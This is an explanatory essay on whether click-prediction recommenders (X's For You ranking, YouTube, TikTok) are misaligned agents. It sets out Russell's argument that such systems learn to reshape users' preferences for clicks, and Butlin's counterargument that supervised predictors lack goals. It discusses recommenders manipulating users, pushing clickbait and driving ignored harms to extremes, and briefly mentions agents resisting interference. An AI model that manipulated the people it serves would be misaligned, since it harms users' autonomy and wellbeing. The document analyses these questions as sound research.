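# Whether Simple Click-Prediction Recommenders Are Goal-Directed Misaligned Agents

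## How click-prediction recommenders work and what is in dispute

A recommender system is software that picks the few posts, videos or products a person will see from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders order the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and they fill the YouTube sidebar and the Netflix home page. In most of them, a statistical model estimates how likely a person is to click, like or watch each item, and the software puts the items with the best estimates near the top. The model bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

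Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others also cite these systems in arguments about AI risk, both as machines that already pursue the wrong objective and as a warning about more capable ones. But the most common recommenders handle one item at a time and do not plan, and critics of the example doubt that they pursue anything. Judging between the two views requires knowing what such a system computes, in what order, and which part of it people call its objective.

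### From logged impressions to a ranked feed

Every time a platform displays an item, it logs an impression, which records the user, the item, the circumstances, and what the user did next. According to an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos.

Engineers use these logs to train a click predictor, a model that estimates p(click | user, item), the probability that a given user clicks a given item. The method is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples whose outcomes are already known. Each impression supplies one example. Let y be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and let p be the model's estimate. The usual measure of error is log loss, averaged over N impressions:

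L = −(1/N) Σ ( y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) )

Only one of the two terms counts for any single impression. If the model predicted a 10% chance of a click, the loss is −log 0.1 (about 2.30) when the user clicked and −log 0.9 (about 0.11) when the user did not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps that lower the average loss.

Over many impressions, log loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true click rate, and much of the later argument depends on this. If one viewer in ten clicks a video, an estimate of 10% gives an average loss of 0.325. Raising the estimate to 30% increases the loss to 0.441, and lowering it to 2% increases it to 0.409, so overstating a video's appeal and understating it both increase the loss. A low loss also doesn't require many clicks. If only one viewer in fifty clicks a video, a correct estimate gives a loss of 0.098, well below the 0.325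 for the more popular video. Training therefore minimizes a measure of prediction error, in which clicks are the outcomes to be predicted.

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of how a large platform turns predictions into a feed. According to the documentation for its May 2026 code release (X, 2026), when a user opens the "For You" feed, the software fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from those accounts and from the whole platform. To search the whole platform, a model turns the user and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, then estimates the probability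 of fifteen actions for each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a block and a report. X adapted this network from Grok, its sister company's language model, so it is far larger than the click predictors of ten years ago, but it does the same kind of task, predicting fifteen outcomes instead of one.

A fixed formula combines the estimates:

Score = Σ weight × P(action)

The software sorts posts by this score and keeps the top of the list. The decision rule is the formula or step that turns predictions into a ranking. In the simplest recommender, the rule is "show the item with the highest p(click)".

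X released its working weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026) listed them for a Russian security site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Some of those weights appear below with invented probabilities for two posts.

| Action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.005% |
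| Score | | 0.043 | 0.068 |

Post B wins because replies are weighted so heavily, even though this user is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If X cut the weight on replies from 5 to 1, Post A would score 0.035 and Post B 0.028, so the order would flip with no change to the model or its predictions. Some readers of the code saw the large negative weight on reports and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov recounts that X's engineers added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like.

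Such weights change often. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that a reply had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 version. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reviews each release with an AI model's help, traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 through three intermediate values to −55.72 in under four months. According to the same thread, the model also predicts whether the viewer will finish a video, but this prediction has a weight of zero in the formula and so doesn't affect the ranking.

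According to Antipov, after scoring posts, X halves the score of an author's second post in a feed and reduces later ones to no less than a quarter of their original scores. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, then reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, distinguishes a "core" ranking, which combines predictions of engagement, from a "full" ranking, which adds other estimates, such as whether an item is clickbait or comes from a fake account. "It ranks by predicted clicks" therefore describes the core of these systems better than the whole.

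The public record also has gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the visible timeline and found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or value that the release leaves out. The August 2026 release filled in much of what was missing, but X still withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as reported in Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Neither gap casts doubt on the basic design, which makes predictions and then combines them in a weighted sum.

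The platform logs which items users click and which they scroll past. Engineers retrain the model on these logs, either on a schedule or more or less continuously, and the cycle repeats. This loop has two consequences that a one-off prediction task would not have. First, the new logs record responses only to items that the previous model ranked high enough to appear. Second, the model's inputs include the user's history, so if a user likes a post that the system showed on Monday, that like is part of the data the system uses to rank posts on Tuesday.

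### Contextual bandits and the use of exploration

A model that learns only from what it has already shown can stay wrong for a long time. If it underrates a new video, the video does not appear, so nobody clicks it and the log never contains the data needed to correct the estimate. The standard mathematical treatment of this problem is the contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them can learn what a machine pays only by playing it, which uses coins that could have gone into the machine that looks best so far.

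A contextual bandit works in rounds. In each round t, the learner sees a context xₜ, such as the user's history, device and time of day, and picks one action aₜ, here the item to display. It then observes a reward rₜ for that item, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for none, but not the rewards the other items would have produced. The formal problem assumes that the choice does not affect the next context. The rule that maps contexts to actions is the learner's policy.

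Theorists measure performance by regret, the expected reward that the learner gives up over T rounds by comparison with the best available policy π*:

Regret(T) = E Σ ( reward of π*(xₜ) − reward of aₜ )

A learner that settles on an inferior item adds to its regret each time it chooses that item, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Keeping regret low requires exploration, which means sometimes choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn about it.

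A recommender that doesn't explore can get stuck showing the worse of two videos. Suppose a platform has shown a familiar video 1,000 times and logged 50 clicks, a rate of 5%. It has shown a new video to the same kind of user 20 times and logged no clicks, though the new video's true rate is 8%. This would happen by chance about one time in five. If the platform always shows the video with the higher observed rate, it will never show the new one again. Over the next 10,000 visits it will miss about 300 clicks, and the logs won't show the loss.

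If the rule instead picks at random on one visit in ten, the new video appears on about 5% of visits and collects clicks at its true rate. After some 33 further showings, which take about 670 visits, its observed rate will on average have climbed past 5%, and the rule switches to it. From then on the new video fills about 95% of the slots instead of none. Over the 10,000 visits, the rule loses roughly 33 clicks in total, counting both the slow start and the later random showings of the weaker video. These figures are averages, and a real rule might switch back and forth for a while before settling. More refined methods also explore, but they do so where the estimate is most uncertain instead of at random.

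Commercial systems do something similar, whether or not they follow the theory. Antipov describes a mechanism in X's August code that moves posts by little-known authors towards the fifteenth or sixteenth position in the feed while the posts have been shown only a few times, to gather data on who responds. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration, and adds that showing people new kinds of content may also give them new interests.

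The bandit problem leaves out the effect of recommendations on users' tastes. Exploration trades a click now for more clicks later, so a bandit optimizes partly for future clicks. But the later gain comes entirely from better knowledge of users as they are. If a strange video gives somebody a lasting taste for strange videos, the formal problem cannot represent that change, because it assumes that the next context does not depend on the last action.

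### Reinforcement learning and two kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The learner again observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, but its action also affects which situation comes next, and it learns to choose actions for the reward they bring over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

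Suppose a lurid video would hold a user for three minutes today but put them off returning tomorrow, while a better one would hold them for two minutes today and bring them back for four tomorrow. If γ is the weight a learner gives to tomorrow's minutes, the lurid video is worth 3 and the better one 2 + 4γ. A myopic learner, which gives later rewards no weight (γ = 0), shows the lurid video, while a learner with γ above 0.25 shows the better one. People worry about reinforcement learning in feeds because a high γ could also favor a video that does poorly today but makes the user easier to hold next month.

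Contextual bandits and click predictors differ from reinforcement learning in which of two kinds of feedback they take into account. In the first kind, a click or its absence indicates how good a choice was, and the learner adjusts its policy. A contextual bandit has this feedback by definition, and a click predictor gets it more slowly, through retraining. In the second kind, the choice changes the user or the user's recorded history, and so changes the situations in which the system will later have to choose. Only reinforcement learning is formulated to take these changes into account, but they occur whichever method a company uses. X's ranking model, for example, takes the user's engagement history as input, and its own earlier rankings helped to produce that history. The bandit's assumption that choices do not affect later contexts is therefore false for a feed like this. It matters to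 the dispute whether anything in the learner responds to this effect.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many platforms use each method. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) reported that the large social media sites mostly applied static machine learning to watch histories, but noted a push inside Google towards reinforcement-learning recommenders. X's 2026 documentation describes a weighted sum of predictions, with no term for the user's later state.

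### Four things that go by the name of "objective"

People who disagree about recommenders often agree on the facts above but use the word "objective" for four different things, which need separate names.

The training loss, such as log loss, is the number that training reduces. It shapes the model, but the software does not compute it to score posts once the model is in service. The decision rule turns the model's output into a ranking every time somebody opens the app. Engineers can rewrite this rule overnight without changing the model, as X's repeated changes to its ranking weights show.

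The operator's metric is the quantity the company wants to raise, such as time spent on the app or advertising revenue. Companies cannot rank posts by this metric directly because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, nobody has a good way to connect showing one post to one user at one moment with revenue or loyalty months later. Platforms therefore rank by predicted engagement as a stand-in, and sometimes replace the stand-in when it fails. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when the site had filled up with misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time, although its commercial interests had presumably not changed.

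A recent TikTok system illustrates the difference between a recommender's training loss and the metric its engineers want to improve. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a model (unrelated to X) that finds candidate videos. Its training loss measures how accurately it can turn random noise into a numerical description of the item that a user went on to choose. TikTok reported the results of two launches as changes in engagement, which rose by 4.1% for one category of content and by 0.011% across the app. The engineers trained the model to reduce the loss in the hope that engagement would rise, then checked on live users whether it had.

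Finally, a goal is an outcome that a system selects its outputs to bring about, as a chess player moves a rook to win the game. It differs from the other three because nobody can identify it from the code or the company's accounts. One has to show that the system picks its outputs because of what they lead to. The field's vocabulary can hide this difference. For instance, Gilbert and colleagues' glossary defines an agent in reinforcement learning as an entity "directing its activity toward achieving goals", so anything engineers call an agent would have goals by definition.

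Of these four, a training loss is the only one that a click predictor clearly has by itself. A recommender that contains the predictor also has a decision rule. The operator's metric belongs to the company and affects the software only through the people who pick the data, set the weights and decide which version to launch. Whether the model, the recommender or the larger arrangement that includes the company also has a goal is an open question, and evidence about the loss, the decision rule or the metric does not answer it without further argument.

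### The dispute

Arguments about dangerous AI agents assume a system that selects actions for their effects on the world. According to these arguments, such a system will look for unforeseen ways to bring about those effects and may resist people who interfere. People disagree about whether a click-prediction recommender is even a weak instance of this. Some say it is, because the system displays whatever it predicts will draw a click, a click is an event in the world, and if changing the user's tastes draws more clicks, the process will tend towards that too. Others say the model only estimates probabilities and the software only sorts them, so no part of the system picks a post for its effect on the user beyond the next tap, or has any stake in that tap. A third view is that both sides define the system too narrowly, since companies also test versions against each other on live users and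 keep the one that raises the metric. This wider process may select for effects that no single model aims at. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether trained recommenders change what people want, and partly about what it takes for a system to do one thing in order to bring about another.

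## The case that recommenders are simple misaligned agents

The best-known argument that recommenders already behave as misaligned agents takes up about a page of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which came out in 2019. Russell offers it near the start of the book as a small sample of what more capable machines might do. Broken into steps, with one premise that he leaves unstated, it runs as follows:

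1. Social media algorithms maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items they present.
2. A more predictable user yields more clicks, because the algorithm can find items that this user will probably click.
3. What people see can change their preferences in ways that make them more predictable. (This is the unstated premise.)
4. A system that maximizes some quantity learns whatever actions raise it, "like any rational entity".
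5. So the algorithm learns to change users' preferences in order to get more clicks.

Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the changes move users towards extremes. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

The first premise is true of the simplest decision rule but not of the training loss, which penalizes overestimates as well as underestimates.

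The second premise needs qualifying, because a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. Suppose two users would each click on one post in ten. The first clicks on whatever suits her mood, which the recommender cannot infer from its logs, so its best estimate for every post is 10%, and 100 posts bring about 10 clicks. The second clicks on every post about one political cause and on no others, so a recommender can fill his feed with that cause and collect close to 100 clicks. Predictability therefore increases clicks when it comes from a strong taste that is easy to detect. But that taste need not be political, and a devoted knitter would serve as well as a partisan. On the political version, Russell remarks that it is hard to imagine which articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. That seems right about articles on centrism, but if the centrist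 loves football, a recommender can show him football articles and serve him as easily as it serves a radical.

### Agency without planning

A click predictor does not deliberate, but a "rational entity" need not deliberate under Russell's definitions. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", and its examples include corporations, nations and thermostats. Such an agent is rational to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In *What is AI?*, a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, Russell explains that a thermostat measures the temperature and uses two rules to switch a heater on or off. He places it at one end of a continuum that has human beings at the other.

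*Human Compatible* uses a bacterium to make a similar point. *E. coli* swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing and tumbles more when glucose is falling. It has no brain, apparently keeps no record of where it has been, and never learns. Russell still credits it with a little intelligence, because its behavior tends to get it what it needs. He then imagines an environment where every glucose trail leads to phenol, a poison, and observes that the bacterium would keep following the trails. A recommender that keeps showing users material they click on but regret would be in much the same position.

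Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. He includes statistical learning, which minimizes expected prediction error, so a click predictor falls under the standard model even without a ranking rule. The machine does not need to contain a description of its objective. Many reinforcement learning agents contain none, because reward affects them only during training, when it strengthens the behaviour that preceded it.

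These definitions allow a stronger version of the argument. A recommender perceives a user's history and acts by displaying posts. Training adjusts what it displays to get more clicks. If some ways of displaying posts get more clicks by changing the user, training will tend to produce them, much as natural selection produced glucose-seeking. This requires neither a plan nor any knowledge of minds. Russell readily accepts that recommenders lack this knowledge. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Computing's *Social media*, he said of these algorithms, "They don't even know that humans exist or have minds."

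Objecting that recommenders are too stupid to be agents therefore doesn't answer Russell. But his definition is so broad that the word "agent" carries little information. A thermostat that hangs beside a hot lamp and leaves the rest of the house freezing is also a misaligned agent by this standard. The definition also leaves open whether training responds to clicks that result from changing the user, which depends on how each learner assigns credit for a click.

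### Later versions and the systems they fit

The argument has taken several forms since 2019, and they do not all describe the same machine.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) presented YouTube, which aimed to maximize viewing time, as the most alarming example of AI that is already misaligned. The article repeated one researcher's report that footage of Trump rallies led to white supremacist videos, videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at Berkeley with Russell, told the magazine that many engineers had made mistakes about the incentives they gave their systems. This version of the argument claims that stronger material keeps people watching, and it doesn't involve predictability. A model that had only learned that joggers watch videos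 about ultramarathons would make the same recommendations.

In the Reith Lectures, Russell repeated the book's point about predictability in almost the same words, but with a slight hedge. The New Statesman (2021) quotes him as saying that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". He also said that the algorithms have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history.

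In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell uses "susceptible" instead of "predictable". This is an improvement, because a predictable user may never click. He says the way to maximize click-through is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else" who will click more readily on later items. He adds that the clickbait and disinformation industries exploit this process. But he attributes the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people to "the mathematical models that we've built", and he concedes that nobody outside the companies knows the real effects, because the companies keep the data to themselves. A mathematical model can show what a given learner would do to a given kind of user, but not which learner a platform runs.

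In an interview with the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, Russell describes the recommender as a reinforcement learner. According to getAbstract's summary, *Human Compatible AI*, he argues that a reinforcement learning policy changes its environment to earn more reward, and that a recommender's environment is the user's brain. Over weeks and months, he says, slightly more extreme content moves people towards positions that make them highly predictable.

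This version of the argument is the most logically sound but applies to the fewest systems. A learner benefits from planning a chain of content only if it gives an early post some credit for later clicks, which means reinforcement learning with a discount factor above zero. For effects that take weeks, the factor has to be very close to one. Suppose a user sees 300 posts a day and the learner discounts by 0.99 per post. A click one day later then has about 5% of the weight of an immediate click, and a click a week later has almost none. For a click a week later to have even half the weight, the factor would have to be about 0.9997. A learner that discounts per day instead of per post could use a lower factor, but someone would have to build it that way.

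Some companies have used reinforcement learning. In 2018, Facebook's engineers described using it to decide which notifications to send. But Gilbert and colleagues found that the large sites mostly ran static models. *Human Compatible* presents its account as what algorithms "typically" do, but the account seems to combine the objective of the common systems, which rank by estimated clicks, with the mechanism of the rarer ones, which learn from consequences over time.

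Russell's recent warnings about advanced AI rely less on this picture. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he still faults his own textbook's agent framework for assuming that an agent maximizes a fixed measure of performance, because no single measure can capture everything that matters. But the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports that he told a summit in India in late 2026 that the field changed course around 2020. Before then, he said, researchers tried to build machines that choose actions likely to succeed. Since then they have trained machines to imitate people, and he expects such machines to pick up human objectives, including staying alive. On that account, a recommender belongs to the older approach.

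### Noise and existing tastes

Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff (2021), asked in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* whether this was happening. He had no doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences in this way, but he was surprised by the claim that current systems do. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so whatever a current algorithm gained from it would be negligible compared with random noise and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like.

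Suppose randomly chosen posts get clicks 5% of the time, and posts that suit a user's present tastes get 12%. Suppose 100 carefully chosen posts would get only 11%, but would shift the user's tastes so that later posts get 12.5%. Serving existing tastes adds seven percentage points and reshaping them adds half a point, so Freitas-Groff is right that serving them brings the bigger gain. But a system can get both gains. It loses one click while it shows the 100 posts and regains it over the next 200, which a heavy user sees within a day. A learner with a long enough horizon would choose to reshape the user's tastes if it could detect the gain.

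Detecting the difference is harder, because telling a rate of 12.5% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 70,000 showings under each policy, even if every showing is independent of the others. One user's history could never reveal the difference, but a platform that pools hundreds of millions of users gets that many showings almost at once. TikTok's engineers considered a 0.011% rise in engagement across the app worth reporting. Noise is therefore a weaker obstacle than a single user's history suggests, provided that something in the system compares whole sequences of posts and not only single posts. Engineers who run experiments on live users make such comparisons, though whether they count as part of the "algorithm" is disputed. A model that fits one click at a time does not make them, so more data will not help it detect the difference.

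Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing what people want from changing what they know. If YouTube introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel, they may well click on the next ten videos from it. An algorithm could gain clicks from such introductions without changing the person's underlying tastes. He read Russell as making the stronger claim that the algorithms change what people want even when what they know stays the same. The reports in Quanta Magazine about jogging and vegetarian cooking could be cases of mere introduction.

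In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell himself points out that reading the Financial Times changes a person's preferences, and that nobody wants to remain a newborn baby forever. This makes it hard to separate discovering a preference from acquiring one. Clicks count the same whether a user has discovered an existing taste for ultramarathons or developed a new one. The distinction matters more for the moral charge of manipulation. Recommenders are meant to help people find things they would have liked all along, and evidence of that alone would not support the charge.

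### Would training select the same model anyway?

One commenter on the online post *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, which recommended a video about the evidence, said that the interesting part of Russell's claim was whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". Another defended Russell, arguing that training produces the model that best minimizes the loss, and that if changing users' preferences is a good way to do this, it hardly matters whether the model intends anything.

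The first commenter agreed to drop the word but thought it was still an open question whether the change in users' preferences helps explain why this model does best in training. They imagined that extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable, and asked whether training would then select a model that showed less of it. The commenter guessed, with some hesitation, that training would select the same model anyway, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks.

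If the guess is right, premise 5 is false for that model. The recommender may still change people, but that change doesn't help explain what it shows them.

Suppose a lurid political post has an 8% chance of a click today and a calm one has a 6% chance, and showing the lurid post also makes a click tomorrow one percentage point more likely. A click predictor that shows the post most likely to be clicked now would choose the lurid one, and so would a reinforcement learner. Both would still choose it if it had no effect on tomorrow's clicks. The thought experiment can't distinguish the two systems in this case because the lurid post's higher chance of a click today is enough to determine the choice.

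A reinforcement learner and a click predictor can choose differently when a post's immediate and later effects on clicks conflict. Suppose the lurid post has a 5% chance of a click today but raises tomorrow's chance by three percentage points, while the calm post has a 6% chance today and no later effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lurid post is worth 5 + 2.7 = 7.7, against 6 for the calm post, so the reinforcement learner shows the lurid post and the click predictor shows the calm one. If the lurid post stopped affecting tomorrow's click, a newly trained reinforcement learner would switch to the calm post. Evidence for the argument in *Human Compatible* would therefore have to show a recommender giving up clicks now because doing so makes the user more likely to click later. It would also have to rule out exploration, in which a recommender gives up clicks now to gather information.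 The familiar stories of escalation don't provide this evidence, because the extreme videos in them presumably did well from the first showing.

Anyone running the test on a real platform would have to compare policies rather than feeds, because the thought experiment is about whether the recommender's policy would change if users' tastes were fixed. Feeds can differ even when the policy is the same. If political posts give people a taste for more politics, their feeds will fill up with politics over the months, which would not happen if their tastes stayed fixed. A click predictor would produce this difference even if it applied exactly the same policy in both cases, because it would be responding to users with different tastes.

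The test has one weakness, which is that a system can have two sufficient reasons for the same act. A man might take a job for both the salary and the short commute when either would have been enough. "The same model anyway" is therefore compatible with a reinforcement learner that also gives weight to later clicks. This possibility doesn't apply to a learner that gives later clicks no credit, and as far as outsiders can tell, most deployed recommenders are closer to that kind.

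### The best answer open to Russell

Russell's side could accept the commenter's guess that extreme content wins because it gets clicks now, and use it to support their own case. A system with a crude objective would then be doing damage that the objective ignores, which is what misalignment means in the standard model, even if the damage isn't a means to anything. getAbstract's summary provides material for this reply. Before discussing reinforcement learning, it describes recommenders that learned to push clickbait, headlines that people tap and then dislike. A click predictor with a simple ranking rule will do that without changing anybody's preferences. YouTube's trouble with misleading thumbnails before 2012 suggests that something like this happened.

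The same summary attributes to Russell a mathematical result, that hard optimization of an incomplete objective drives the variables it ignores to extreme values. Suppose a feed has 100 places, and users click on lurid posts 8% of the time and calm ones 6%. A system that counts only clicks gives all 100 places to lurid posts, and it would do the same if the rates were 6.1% and 6%. The objective leaves out users' anger, so the system does nothing to limit it. The result does not hold in every case. People tire of repetition, so a mixed feed gets more clicks than a uniform one, and optimizing for clicks does not affect variables that have no connection to them. Still, the result does not require the system to have foresight, and it applies to the most common recommenders.

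Russell can keep his original argument for platforms that do use reinforcement learning over long periods. It then becomes a claim about particular products, which the companies' records could confirm or refute.

Describing changes in users as a side effect weakens the case, because it drops the claim that recommenders change users in order to get more clicks. *If We Succeed* warns of machines that take preemptive steps to ensure they achieve a stated objective. A recommender that sacrificed clicks today to make its users easier to influence next month would be a small, unintelligent example. A recommender that shows lurid posts because people click on them, and changes people in the process, has the wrong objective but takes no such steps.

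## The case that they are predictors without goals

A recommender that never gives up a click now to gain later ones may have no goal at all. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the most detailed argument for this view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Machine learning researchers call reinforcement learners "agents" but don't use the word for systems trained by supervised learning, and Butlin thinks they are right. He does not discuss recommenders, but his argument depends on the difference between the two kinds of training.

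Butlin is looking for the most basic difference between agents and everything else, so he sets aside planning, emotion and reflection on one's motives. He says agents can succeed or fail. A glacier moves down a valley, but it can't do so well or badly. A heart can pump well or badly but still isn't an agent, so having a function is not enough. To find what else agency requires, Butlin looks at how a system came to behave as it does.

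### Dretske's conditions and the image classifier

Butlin starts from the work of Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, a system's outputs of some type are actions if they meet three conditions:

1. The system has internal states that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the outputs when it is in those states.
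3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three requirements. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and a link forms between the state and the pecking. If the state had occurred in response to pebbles instead, no link would have formed. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with temperature and turns on the heat, but it fails the learning requirement because the manufacturer built in the link. The bacterium in Russell's *Human Compatible* also fails this requirement because it never learns.

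Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network assigns a probability to every category, and an algorithm then adjusts the network to make the correct label more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training has preserved this causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin says that it pursues no goal and that it would be unnatural to call it an agent.

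Dretske's defenders could reply by pointing to his fuller account, which, according to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, requires a desire as well as a belief. On that account, seeing the pellets leads to pecking only in a bird with the right motivation, and AlexNet has no obvious counterpart to hunger. But this reply depends on an account of what a desire would be in a machine, and Butlin's own proposal can be read as one.

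A click predictor meets the three conditions in the same way AlexNet does. Some internal pattern correlates with users who follow football, and training links that pattern to high click estimates for match highlights because those users click on them. If the three conditions were enough for agency, both click predictors and spam filters would be agents.

### Credit for later rewards

Butlin emphasizes two differences between supervised and reinforcement learning. A supervised learner receives the correct output for each input, while a reinforcement learner receives only a reward. A supervised learner's outputs also have no effect on its next input, while a reinforcement learner's actions help determine the next situation it faces.

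His main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the state that followed, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position worth 10 points. Once the system has learned the position's value, and with γ at 0.9, the error for the move is 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for that move rises. Over many games, the estimates for earlier moves that lead to it rise too. The system can then choose the move that scores nothing over one that scores 3 points but leads to no further points.

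Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and builds his definition of agency on it. On his "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and learning helped to make them do so.
2. The process that shaped these outputs is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

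Many designs count as agents by this definition, including R-Max and Monte Carlo control. R-Max learns a model of its environment and looks several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control works without a model, by averaging the reward that followed each choice and moving towards the choices with the best averages. A robot with a pre-programmed route through a maze is not an agent, because it has learned nothing, and neither is a planner whose programmer supplied the model. Butlin writes that systems that solve multi-armed bandit problems are "not generally" agents, because the state of their environment never changes, so they have no effects on later inputs to exploit.

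Butlin makes the same distinction in terms of goals. Learning gives functions to the parts of a system, so the weights that detect pandas have a function, much as a heart does. But the whole system has a goal only if its outputs can be explained by their contribution to reward over an episode.

### What a click predictor's training leaves out

A click predictor's update lacks one term that DQN's has, γQ(s′, a′), which is the value of whatever comes next. With γ = 0, DQN's temporal difference error becomes R − Q(s, a), the reward minus the estimate. A click predictor usually computes a raw score and converts it into the probability p. Reducing log loss moves that score in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a click and 0 for none. If the reward is a click, the two expressions are the same. Without the γQ(s′, a′) term, a post that makes the user more likely to click tomorrow gets no credit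 for tomorrow's click.

AlexNet is a simpler case than a recommender, because its label for one picture has no effect on the next picture, while a recommender's choices change its later inputs through the user's history. Butlin discusses a similar case, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word of existing text. The model's guesses don't change the text during training, but in use, software adds each new word to the model's input, so an ability to choose words for the sake of later ones would be valuable. Butlin argues that such a model lacks this ability, because its training gave it no chance to learn from the effects of its outputs.

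That reason does not quite apply to recommenders, because engineers retrain them on logs that their earlier recommendations helped to produce. But Butlin also argues that even if AlexNet's outputs did affect its inputs, its learning method does not account for sequences. This other reason does apply to a click predictor, because its loss treats each impression separately.

A modern click predictor may still learn a good deal about sequences. X's ranking model takes a user's recent activity as input, so it could learn that people who have just watched two videos about sharpening knives tend to click on a third. Learning how earlier recommendations affect later clicks would partly meet Butlin's second condition. But the model uses this information only to estimate the response to the next post. Neither the training nor the ranking formula adds up clicks over a session.

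Engineers could change this without changing their method. They could label each impression with the number of clicks the user made over the following week, fit the same kind of model, rank posts by its estimates, and retrain on the new logs. This would be very close to Monte Carlo control, though the engineers might still call it supervised learning. The result would be an agent by Butlin's definition. Classifying a given recommender therefore requires knowing what period its labels cover. For instance, when YouTube replaced clicks with expected watch time, its recommender would have become an agent if the label included videos watched later in the session, but not if it covered only the recommended video.

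Like DQN, a contextual bandit learns from reward, but it updates only its estimate of the immediate reward, even on a feed where its choices affect later contexts. It therefore fails Butlin's second condition for the same reason the click predictor does, unless exploration makes a difference.

A learner that gives later rewards very little weight (γ = 0.001) meets the definition and one that gives them none (γ = 0) does not, although the two would produce almost identical feeds. It therefore seems better to treat agency as a matter of degree. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts Butlin's condition as the minimum for planning, but makes planning only one of five dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, and acting for reasons. On the planning dimension, a click predictor scores zero, and a recommender that takes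 account of next month's clicks scores higher than one that considers only the current session.

### Copies and frozen systems

Supervised learning can copy the behaviour of any reinforcement learner. A policy is a function from situations to actions, so engineers can record an agent's choices and fit a model to them. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent, because its training never responded to the consequences of its choices. Instrumental value explains the copy's behaviour only because it explains the original's.

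This verdict could look strange when applied to a real platform. A company might use reinforcement learning to train a slow, compute-heavy policy that shows people a weaker video today because that brings them back next month. Its engineers might then train a smaller, faster model to imitate the policy's choices and use that model to run the feed. By this verdict, an agent would no longer be picking the videos, but users would see the same ones as before, so any concern about manipulation would remain.

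Butlin accepts that agency depends on history. By his account, a reinforcement learner frozen after training is still an agent, while a perfect replica of a human adult that formed by chance in a swamp would not be one at first. He takes this view because a test based only on what happens at the moment of choice would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before producing an output. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a different test: agents are systems that would act differently if they "knew" that the world worked differently.

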